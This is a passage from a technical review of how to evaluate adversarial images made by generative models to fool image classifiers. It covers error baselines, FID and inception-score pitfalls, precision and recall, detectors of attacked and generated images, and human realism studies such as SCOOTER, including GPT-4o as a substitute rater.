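| The same faces | InceptionResNetV2 | 14 |
| ImageNet labels after filtering, Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 | 28 |
| ImageNet labels before filtering, Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 | 60 |
| 861 ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion | ViT-H | 58 |

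These raw rates combine the classifier's mistakes with the generator's. ViT-H gets only about 11% of real ImageNet photographs wrong, so faults in the generated pictures probably account for much of its 58% error rate. Stöckl's prompts were dictionary definitions, such as "a member of the genus Canis" for a dog, and the count includes black squares produced by a safety filter. ViT-H recognised 72% of the building pictures but only 27% of the animal pictures, and it recognised none of the pictures for 162 of the 376 animal classes.

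VGG19 recognised 96% of the generated sad faces, but InceptionResNetV2 recognised 36% of the same images, so most of InceptionResNetV2's errors are more likely to come from the classifier than from the images. A baseline applies only to one combination of classifier, generator and set of classes, so a tester can't take it from another paper.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, use the same measurement to judge generators. Their "GAN-test" score is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. They treat a score well below the classifier's accuracy on real images as evidence of a poor generator. An attack paper without a baseline would count these disagreements between classifier and generator as successes. Shmelkov et al. also warn that a generator that had memorised a single training image would score very well, so a low baseline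 error doesn't show that the generator covers the whole class.

The baseline can be close to the ordinary test error when the generator was trained on the classifier's training data. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) used many classifiers' accuracy on BigGAN images as a direct prediction of their test accuracy. The $R^2$ score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet.

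Retries raise the baseline as well as the success rate. If a classifier gets 28% of unguided images wrong, five independent tries would yield at least one misclassified image 81% of the time. NatADiff and the ImageNet version of AdvDiff each allow five attempts. The 81% does not apply to them directly, because their attempts are not independent and aim for a particular wrong label, but a fair baseline would still need five tries.

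### From 1,000 images to an adjusted rate

Take an invented test with 1,000 starting noises. From each one, the tester generates one image with the attack and one without, and allows no retries. Five people then label every image that the classifier got wrong:

| | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier disagrees with the intended class | 900 | 250 |
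| People see the intended class | 630 | 120 |
| People see the class the classifier named | 150 | 60 |
| People see some other class | 30 | 20 |
| Unrecognisable, or no majority | 90 | 50 |

The raw success rate is 90%. Song's way of counting gives 630/900, or 70%. The confirmed rate is 630/1,000, or 63%, and the confirmed baseline is 12%, so the attack added 51 percentage points. Subtracting the raw baseline of 25% from the confirmed 63% would be a mistake, because the label check removed the generator's failures only from the confirmed figure.

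The tester can also compare the two images made from each noise sample. Suppose 530 samples gave a confirmed error only with the attack, 20 only without it, and 100 both with and without it. The difference is again 510 in 1,000, with a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points.

A stricter measure counts only the noises whose unguided image shows the intended class and is classified correctly, which is the closest equivalent to starting from correctly classified photographs. It requires human labels for the 750 unguided images that the classifier got right. If people see the intended class in 740 of those images, and the attack produces confirmed errors from 500 of the 740 corresponding noises, the success rate is 68%.

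Labelling is the main expense, but labelling a random sample is enough. If 900 of 1,000 images are misclassified, and people label 200 of those 900 and confirm 70%, the estimated success rate is 63%, with a margin of about 6 points.

### What to report

- Attempts: the number of starting points, the number of tries at each one and what changes between tries.
- Failures: the starts that never fooled the classifier, and separate counts of flipped-label images, unrecognisable images and images of some other class.
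- Labels: who labelled the images, which answers they could give, how many votes decided a label and how often the vote was unanimous.
- Baseline: the raw and confirmed error rates without the attack, using the same prompts, starting noise and number of tries.
- Selection rules: which classes, prompts or images the tester dropped, and whether the label check covered the same classes as the success rate.

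## Automated realism scores and machine detection

An image can pass the label check and still look artificial. Most papers on generated adversarial images judge realism with automated scores, which take little computation even for thousands of images. Each score measures something narrower than realism, and several depend on a classifier that the attack may also have fooled.

### What FID compares

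To compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the tester runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and keeps the 2,048 features that the network computes just before its class scores. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, give the formula as

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

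where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated images, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature instead of 2,048, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the generated ones 0.60 and 0.10, the FID is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

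FID uses only the mean and covariance of each whole set, so it can't show that any single image is realistic. To see how one picture affects the score, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had to add it to 49,999 others. A set with a good FID can easily contain some unreadable pictures.

The formula also doesn't use class labels. Suppose an attack generates a banana whenever the tester asks for a burger, and vice versa. If the tester asks for equal numbers of both, the FID could be the same as if every image matched the request.

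FID can also improve without the images looking any better. The 2,048 features are one linear step away from Inception's class scores, so they mostly reflect ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated images so that Inception's top labels occurred as often as they did among real images. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets, but lowered the distance by only 0.3% to 2.1% when they used features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels. An attack that changes Inception's labels can likewise raise or lower FID.

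FID's reliability also depends on sample size. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that FID clearly separated diffusion images from ImageNet photographs only with more than 2,000 samples. With 2,000 images, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 1,999, so the set shows no variation in at least 49 of the 2,048 feature directions. Collins and colleagues used 2,000 images per test, and Huang and Tang used 1,000.

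FID tends to be worse for small image sets, which probably explains an odd result in the NatADiff paper. Collins and colleagues compared unmodified photographs from a standard set of only 1,000 with ImageNet's validation set and measured an FID of 58.0. Images from plain adversarial guidance scored between 48.5 and 51.0, as if they were more realistic than the photographs.

FIDs from different papers are not comparable. DiffAttack has an FID of 20.5 in the AdvDiff paper, 48.6 in Huang and Tang's and about 64 in the NatADiff paper. The AdvDiff paper applied DiffAttack to generated images instead of photographs, which explains part of the difference.

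### Inception score and transfer

The inception score uses the same network but no real images. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, write it as

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is Inception's set of class probabilities for image $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all the images, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. The score runs from 1 to 1,000. It is high when Inception is confident about each image and its answers cover many classes.

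Images can meet both conditions without looking realistic. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, optimised random noise images until they had an inception score of 136.8. They also lowered the score of real ImageNet photographs from 250.7 to 3.1 by changing each pixel value by at most 0.005, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. Another set of noise images, optimised for FID, reached 1.05, far better than any attack in this field achieves. They found that FID was harder to manipulate in these ways when an adversarially trained Inception network computed the features.

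An attack on another classifier can unintentionally distort the inception score, because its images may also fool Inception. For example, a set of 1,000 clear pictures, one per class, scores 1,000 if Inception assigns all its probability to the right class each time. If the attack makes Inception split its probability evenly between the right class and a wrong one, with the wrong classes also spread evenly, the score drops to 500, although the pictures look just as clear to people. If the attack transfers completely and Inception assigns all its probability to the wrong class, the score returns to 1,000.

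Complete transfer seems to have had this effect in Collins's tests. NatADiff images made against Inception-v3 with similar wrong classes fooled it 99.4% of the time and had an inception score of 47.0. Those made against ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 only 68.3% of the time, but their inception score was just slightly lower, at 43.2.

### AdvDiff's figures

Dai and colleagues compared image quality with and without an attack on ResNet-50. The table also shows the share of images that Inception-v3 misclassified in their transfer test. LDM is the latent diffusion model that AdvDiff uses.

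| Images | Fooled Inception-v3 (%) | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, no attack | – | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff | 14.9 | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 42.7 | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| AdvDiffuser | 20.0 | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DiffAttack | 43.9 | 20.5 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| BigGAN, no attack | – | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
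| Song's search on BigGAN | 35.3 | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

AdvDiff has the best FID of any attack, but it also starts from the better generator. The attack raised FID by just under a third for both the diffusion model and BigGAN, so FID is weak evidence that guidance damages images less than a GAN search does. AdvDiff's advantage is much clearer in the inception score, which fell by 11%, compared with 48% for BigGAN.

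Transfer may explain some of that difference, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it heavily affects the score. AdvDiff's targeted images rarely fooled Inception-v3, while the BigGAN images and the untargeted AdvDiff images fooled it more often and lost over 40% of their score. But transfer can't explain the whole difference. AdvDiffuser's images fooled Inception-v3 only 20% of the time, yet their score fell by 46%, and their low precision suggests that many of them did look worse.

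### Precision, recall and flipped labels

FID combines image quality and variety in one number, which can be badly misleading. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) describe two versions of a face generator with nearly the same FID. One drew good faces, while the other drew more varied faces, almost all of low quality.

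They measure quality and variety separately:

1. Use a classifier, VGG-16, to turn every real and generated image into a list of features.
2. Draw a sphere around each real image's features, reaching as far as its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
3. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside one of those.

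In the table above, Song's search lowers BigGAN's precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises its recall from 0.21 to 0.35. Dai and colleagues treat precision as a measure of quality and interpret the rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels.

This interpretation of recall is doubtful because the calculation uses no class labels. A sharp image of a banana that should have been a burger still lies among real images, so it need not lower precision. It could raise recall if it resembles real bananas that BigGAN normally fails to produce, but any other increase in variety could also raise recall.

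Loosening truncation, for example, lowers precision and raises recall, as the attack does. Truncation shrinks latent vectors towards their average. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw this effect when they gradually removed truncation from a face generator, and *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) reproduces the experiment. Without the attack, BigGAN's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.21 look like those of a heavily truncated generator. A search that pushes its latent vectors away from the average would lower precision and raise recall even if every label stayed correct.

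Broken images can also raise recall. Suppose there is one feature, and each image's sphere reaches only to its nearest neighbour of the same kind. Three real images lie at 1, 2 and 4, and three generated images at 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. All the generated images lie inside the real spheres, so precision is 1. Their own spheres are too small to contain a real image, so recall is 0. If the attack ruins the last generated image and moves it to 7, precision falls to 2/3, but that image's sphere now has radius 4.5 and contains the real image at 4, so recall rises to 1/3.

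Another row in Dai's results contradicts a simple reading of precision and recall. Song's search on SAGAN, a weaker GAN, raised both recall, from 0.51 to 0.57, and precision, from 0.50 to 0.58. The attack surely didn't improve the images, since FID, for which lower is better, rose from 41.9 to 52.8.

The MNIST user study is better evidence than an automated score that GAN searches change an image's true class, because people looked at the images. To get similar evidence automatically, a tester could compute precision separately for each intended class. A picture of a banana generated for the class "burger" would then count as realistic only if it fell among real burger images, which it usually wouldn't.

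### Scores for a single image

LPIPS and SSIM, the similarity measures used earlier to look for hidden perturbations, need a reference image, such as the unguided image from the same noise. They measure how much the attack changed the picture, not whether either version looks real. If the generator produces a deformed dog and the attack barely alters it, both scores will be excellent. NatADiff, which is meant to change the visible content, should score badly even when its pictures are good.

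No-reference scores are computed from a single image. BRISQUE compares the brightness patterns of neighbouring pixels with those of natural photographs, and lower is better. It can detect noise and blur but does not assess what the picture shows, so a sharp image of a five-legged dog may still get a good score. TReS uses a neural network to predict how people would rate an image's quality, and higher is better.

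The untargeted version of AdvDiff scores better on BRISQUE (16.2 against 18.1, where lower is better), but the targeted version scores better on TReS (82.1 against 76.8, where higher is better). Dai and colleagues do not report either score for unattacked images, so we can't tell how much the attack reduced image quality.

They also take the BigGAN images' good no-reference scores and poor LPIPS and SSIM scores as further proof of flipped labels. But the same pattern would appear if the search produced a clean picture of the right object in a new pose or against another background.

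The realism score is a version of precision for single images. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) uses it to check its own method, which scores an image by the density around its latent vector. This density score could help detect when a GAN search has moved into unfamiliar latent space, but neither score confirms that the image's label is correct.

### NatADiff's distance to natural errors

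Collins and colleagues computed FID twice, against ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs and against ImageNet-A, the photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected because a classifier got them wrong. A low distance to ImageNet-A is supposed to show that the generated images resemble natural errors. These are the results for attacks on ResNet-50:

| Images | FID to validation set | FID to ImageNet-A | Inception score |
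|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photographs | 58.0 | 94.7 | 55.0 |
| DiffAttack | 64.1 | 76.8 | 26.8 |
| ACA | 65.0 | 77.9 | 23.9 |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 48.9 | 92.4 | 38.3 |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 50.2 | 92.7 | 38.5 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 66.5 | 77.3 | 26.0 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 51.4 | 95.9 | 43.2 |

With random wrong classes, NatADiff's images are much closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance, but further from ordinary photographs. Switching to similar wrong classes moves the images back towards ordinary photographs and away from ImageNet-A. Collins and colleagues explain that natural errors often mix features of very different classes, and that it is hard for a diffusion model to draw such mixtures without artifacts. Similar classes are easier to blend, so the pictures look better but resemble ImageNet-A less.

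In the tests on ResNet-50, the similar-class version of NatADiff transfers best, but its images are slightly further from ImageNet-A than those made with plain guidance. The abstract presents high transfer and closeness to natural errors as joint advantages of the method, although in these tests they come from different settings.

It's also unclear whether images with a low distance to ImageNet-A look like natural errors. DiffAttack gets as close as NatADiff by editing ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues attribute this to source photographs that were already close to ImageNet-A, but in their table those photographs have a distance of 94.7, among the highest. Even NCF, an attack that only recolours photographs, reduced the distance to 85.5.

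A likelier explanation is that Inception classifies both ImageNet-A photographs and images damaged by an attack with low confidence. In the table, the three sets closest to ImageNet-A also have the three lowest inception scores. The pattern does not hold for NatADiff's attack on ViT-H with random classes, where the images were so poor that they were far from both reference sets (88.0 and 93.5).

The mix of classes also distorts the comparison, because ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A fairer test would generate images of those 200 classes in the same proportions and include an unguided set made from the same prompts.

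### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images look for traces that generators leave. DIRE, for example, rebuilds an image with a diffusion model and examines the reconstruction error. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) cut the accuracy of three such detectors, including DIRE, to nearly 0% with pixel changes of at most 8/255.

A detector's performance also depends on which generator made the image. In *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), the detectors LaRE² and AEROBLADE failed on GAN images after being set up with diffusion images. So if a detector misses an adversarial image made with a GAN, the reason may be the GAN and not the attack.

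*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested both detectors of generated images and detectors of adversarial perturbations. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Diff-PGD attack combines PGD with a diffusion model to keep its results realistic.

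| Detector | Built to find | PGD | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Detection | Generated images | – | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Universal-Detector | Generated images | – | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| DIRE | Generated images | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SPAD | Perturbations | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| EPSAD | Perturbations | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Perturbation Forgery | Perturbations | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

EPSAD detects PGD images almost perfectly but rates most Diff-PGD images as cleaner than real photographs. It scores images with a diffusion model, which may rate an image as especially normal if a diffusion model has just processed it. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) passes images through a diffusion model and trains a classifier to tell attacked from clean results. This method may have the same problem, because it relies on attacked photographs fitting the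 diffusion model badly, and an image that came out of such a model should fit it well.

Perturbation Forgery, Wang and colleagues' method, is trained without examples of diffusion attacks. It measures the noise that a simple gradient attack adds to photographs, varies the noise statistics, and adds the new noise to half of the training photographs, mostly around edges in the important parts. A network then learns to distinguish these photographs from the untouched half. Without the restriction to edges, the AUROC on DiffAttack falls from 0.92 to 0.52, so the detector seems to rely on fine local noise. It might therefore help against hidden perturbations, but there is less reason to expect it to work on NatADiff, which suppresses them.

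### Generated is not the same as adversarial

All of these attacks start from photographs, and the clean images in the comparison are photographs that no generative model has processed. A detector could score well on DiffAttack by picking up signs that Stable Diffusion rebuilt the image, whether or not it was attacked. *TGIF2* (2026) points out that authentic images trigger detectors after a generative model has processed them without changing their meaning. To isolate the effect of the attack, Wang and colleagues would have needed a third set of images, made by inverting and rebuilding the same photographs without the attack.

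For images generated from noise, the control is the unguided version, and a good detector of generated images should flag both. If it flags 95% of guided images and 93% of unguided ones, a flag is almost no evidence that an image is adversarial. Wang and colleagues did not test images generated from scratch, and it seems to be an open question whether guidance makes such images easier to spot. I expect the answer to depend on the attack. VENOM's images stay so close to their unguided versions that only a perturbation detector would have much chance of telling the two apart.

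Out-of-distribution detectors have a different purpose, which is to identify unusual inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as giving each image an anomaly score meant to separate ordinary test images from images of a different distribution. Their ImageNet-O dataset tests this with photographs that show objects outside the classifier's list of classes but otherwise resemble ImageNet's. A clear picture of a burger, however, belongs to a known class even if the classifier labels it "banana", so a detector of unknown classes should not flag it.

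In the closest test of such a detector, Wang and colleagues ran ODIN, an established out-of-distribution detector, on two attacks that use GANs to alter the make-up in face photographs. ODIN's AUROC was 0.63 and 0.70, compared with 0.97 and 0.90 for SPAD.

Wang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but even a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would be of limited use as a filter when attacks are rare. It might catch 75% of attacked images while flagging 10% of clean ones. If one upload in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would be adversarial.

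## Testing realism with human viewers

What a study of human viewers establishes depends on the question put to them. Studies of adversarial images have mostly used three:

- What class does this image show? The answers establish the label, but people can label a picture correctly even if it looks obviously artificial.
- Which of these two images is synthetic? Viewers who can't tell will be right half the time.
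- Has this image been modified? Viewers judge one picture at a time, without the original beside it.

### Picking out the synthetic image

Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with an MNIST digit and asked workers to find the synthetic one. For comparison, they ran PGD on ordinary digits, raising the pixel limit to 0.31 against one certified classifier and 0.2 against the other. At those limits, PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time, about as often as their GAN search.

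Workers picked out the generated digits 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% and 87.6% for the PGD digits. If workers guess whenever they can't spot the synthetic digit, a score of 76.8% means they spotted it in about 54% of pairs and guessed correctly in half of the other 46%. By the same calculation, 92.9% means they spotted it in 86% of pairs.

Heavy pixel noise is a weak baseline for judging realism. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison with a one-step gradient attack, and their viewers found the latent-space changes more natural 78% of the time. Unattacked digits from the same GAN would have been a more useful comparison, but Song and colleagues did not include any. We therefore can't tell how much of the artificial look came from the search and how much from the 2018 generator.

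In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) included unattacked generated pictures as a baseline. They used a classifier's gradient to adjust StyleGAN's pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, cars and cats. One version of the attack changes the style variables, which control features such as viewpoint and furniture, and the other changes the noise inputs, which control fine detail. Workers judged whether each picture was real or generated. They called 74.7% of the unattacked pictures real, 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style. With 2,400 pictures in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 2.5 points, so the noise attack had no detectable effect and the style attack had a small one. In a separate label check, the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.7%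 of the noise-based pictures and 98.7% of the style-based ones.

The study by Poursaeed and colleagues shows only that their attack reduces realism slightly, which doesn't establish their claim that the adversarial images are indistinguishable from natural ones. They also showed workers 2,400 real photographs but don't report how many the workers called real. If workers called 95% of them real, the generated pictures were easy to tell apart from the photographs as a group, but if the figure was 75%, they weren't.

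*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a result much closer to chance for cAdv, an attack that recolours parts of a photograph. Workers saw a recoloured photograph and an unmodified one for three seconds and chose the more realistic. They chose the recoloured one 47.6% of the time, and the paper concludes that they had a hard time telling the two apart. But with at least 6,000 judgements, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points if the judgements were independent, so the small shortfall from 50% is probably real. An ordinary significance test can detect such a shortfall but can't show whether it is small enough to ignore.

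### How SCOOTER works

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to answer that question for edited photographs. They call an attack imperceptible if people's average rating of its images is within a set tolerance of their average rating of the source photographs, regardless of how much the pixels change.

They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies. Each participant went through three stages:

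1. Read five colour-blindness images and get all of them right.
2. Read an explanation of common edits, such as filters and recolouring, then find the modified image in at least five of six pairs.
3. Rate 106 images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). These were 50 unmodified photographs, 50 adversarial images from a single attack, and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and three had a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

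Across six experiments, 346 people completed all the stages and gave 17,300 ratings to each kind of image. Screening removed many others. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems. Many of those who failed the colour test never chose "I don't see a digit", so the test probably excluded inattentive people as well as colour-blind ones.

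The source photographs were 2,966 ImageNet pictures that each showed a single object and had no visible editing. The target classifier, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255, labelled all of them correctly with high confidence.

These viewers were more suspicious than most people because they had seen examples of edits, knew that some of the images were modified, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by spotting them. If they had missed the changes, that would be strong evidence that people overlook them, but the fact that they noticed shows only that attentive viewers can.

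### Why similarity needs an equivalence test

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference. Finding none doesn't show that two sets of images look alike, because a study with five participants would rarely find anything. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of the real photographs minus that of the attacked ones. The tester chooses a margin, here ±0.2, and tries to reject two hypotheses:

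$$\Delta < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta > 0.2.$$

The images count as equivalent only if the data reject both null hypotheses, $\Delta \le -0.2$ and $\Delta \ge 0.2$, at the 5% level. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests (TOST). It is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose two studies both estimate a gap of 0.09, one precisely and one roughly:

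| Standard error | 95% interval | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.17 | Finds a difference | 0.02 to 0.16 | Passes |
| 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.29 | Finds none | −0.07 to 0.25 | Fails |

The precise study detects a difference and shows that it is negligible. The rough study can establish neither a difference nor equivalence, although a careless author might report it as proof that viewers can't tell the images apart.

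AdvPP, the attack that samples from a diffusion model fine-tuned on one photograph, produced images with an average rating of −0.52. The real photographs in the same experiment averaged 0.59, so $\Delta$ is 1.11. The data easily reject $\Delta < -0.2$, because the photographs did not look less real than the attacked images. They can't reject $\Delta > 0.2$, because the estimated gap is more than five times the margin. AdvPP therefore fails the test, and it would have failed even with a margin of one point.

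The margin has a weak basis. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the widest case, the group average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. This range reflects sampling noise, not the smallest difference that matters to viewers. It also understates the noise by roughly half, because groups of 50 drawn from only 61 or 74 people overlap heavily. These problems would matter if an attack had nearly passed, but none did.

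### What viewers noticed

The table gives the average ratings from the six experiments. The first three attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models.

| Attack | Fooled the target (%) | Attacked images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
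| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A later revision of the paper adds a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which makes its images against a group of surrogate classifiers. It also failed, with a gap of 1.01.

The two attacks with the smallest gaps rarely worked. AdvPP fooled the robust target on 8.1% of the photographs and GA-DMI-FSA on 3.6%, while NCF fooled it on 92.2% and was the easiest to notice. But a more effective attack wasn't always easier to notice, since ACA fooled the target three times as often as SemAdv and had a slightly smaller gap. SemAdv only shifts a picture's hue and saturation, yet viewers noticed it less than the more sophisticated DiffAttack, which often left unnaturally smooth textures or damaged any writing in the picture.

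In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants also trusted the real photographs less and spent about eight seconds on each image instead of six. Subtle edits seem to have made them doubt genuine pictures too. The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the attacked images alone.

The cAdv result is very different from the near-chance score in the earlier paired test. Participants in SCOOTER had no three-second limit, and they had just read about recolouring. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that attacks may have to make more conspicuous changes to fool a robust target, and that earlier researchers may have chosen flattering examples.

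### GPT-4o and automated scores as substitutes

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, at an estimated $4.90 for a full set of 2,966 pictures. They gave it one image at a time, with similar instructions and the same scale as the human viewers. They also combined eight automated measures into a single score for apparent quality. On each measure, the best of the six attacks got 5 points and the worst got 0.

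| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Flagged by GPT-4o (%) | Combined automated score | Images scored (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29.5 | 17 | 240 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61.4 | 11 | 1,270 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89.1 | 21 | 420 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 88.7 | 21 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90.2 | 19 | 910 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 94.7 | 31 | 2,740 |

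GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively and roughly nine in ten images from four of the attacks negatively. It gave negative ratings to only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's. If GPT-4o rates most of an attack's images negatively, the tester can probably postpone the human study and improve the attack first. People may still notice the changes even if GPT-4o rates few of the images negatively.

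GPT-4o looks more useful when judged by the gaps between its average ratings than by its flags. It gave AdvPP's images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, but gave the photographs 1.81. When the attacks are ranked by gap, GPT-4o's order matches the human order except for DiffAttack, which GPT-4o placed last. A tester who uses a model as a screen should therefore have it rate the original photographs too and compare the averages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better, and testers can check this against the published SCOOTER ratings.

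The combined automated score almost reverses the human ranking. It puts NCF, the most noticeable attack, far ahead, and places AdvPP and ACA at the bottom. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that automated measures don't match human perception.

Sample size may explain much of the reversal, however. They scored every successful image from each attack, about 2,740 for NCF but only 240 for AdvPP. One of the eight measures is a version of FID that uses features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. It was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP, where lower is better. Apart from cAdv, the attacks with more images always had the lower distance. As with ordinary FID, a small set tends to score worse regardless of how good its images look. A fair comparison would use sets of equal size made from the same photographs.

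Comparisons of individual images avoid this problem and still support using human viewers. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an attacked image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, agreed best with people on four of the six attacks. Its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. NCF had about one rating per image, and DiffAttack and ACA had about two, so noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation for these attacks. Too few ratings can't explain the low correlation for AdvPP, whose images had about ten each.

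### How far the SCOOTER results extend

SCOOTER tested edits made to fool one robust classifier. Fooling an undefended ResNet-50 would probably require smaller changes, which viewers might overlook more often. Fazlija and colleagues argue that their choice of target does not explain the results, because an image's rating had almost no correlation with how many of four other classifiers it fooled. But that analysis reuses the images made against the robust classifier, so it can't show how visible the changes would be in images made against a weaker one.

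The study also did not include photographs that a diffusion model had rebuilt without an attack. DiffAttack and ACA both pass the picture through Stable Diffusion, so viewers may have noticed signs of the rebuilding as well as the attack. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were over-represented. Younger and older participants rated the images differently, but no age group's averages contradicted the overall results.

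SCOOTER's definition excludes images generated from noise, which is its biggest limit for testers who make them. All the attacks in the study edit photographs, so we can't use its results to judge whether people would accept a guided diffusion image as real.

### Human studies of diffusion images made from scratch

Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a far larger study of ordinary diffusion images, none of which came from an attack on a classifier. They collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 participants on 450 generated images and 149 real ones. How well participants told them apart depended on scene complexity, the kind of flaw in the image, viewing time, and whether the generated images had been selected by hand. A realism figure for adversarial images therefore means little unless the tester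 reports the viewing time and how the images were chosen.

In the human studies of diffusion images made to cause classifier errors, participants have judged labels rather than realism. Dai and colleagues had participants look for flipped labels among AdvDiff's digits. The researchers also claim that AdvDiff's perturbations are imperceptible and that image quality depends largely on the unguided diffusion model, but they tested neither claim on viewers. For *ImageNet-D*, whose images come from ordinary prompts, 679 workers selected pictures in which they could recognise the main object or the object could serve the purpose of the named class. They agreed 91% of the time. These criteria suit a test set with deliberately odd materials and textures, because an object such as a freckled spatula still belongs to its class.

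*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly guidance can affect the label people give an image. The researchers guided a diffusion model towards digits on which one classifier was uncertain or two classifiers disagreed, for example a digit that one classified as a 3 and the other as a 7. They excluded the 154 of 400 participants who failed control trials, which left 116,715 answers about which digit each image showed. People disagreed with one another on more than half of the 19,943 images. For about a fifth of the images, more than 20% of the answers named neither of the two target digits.

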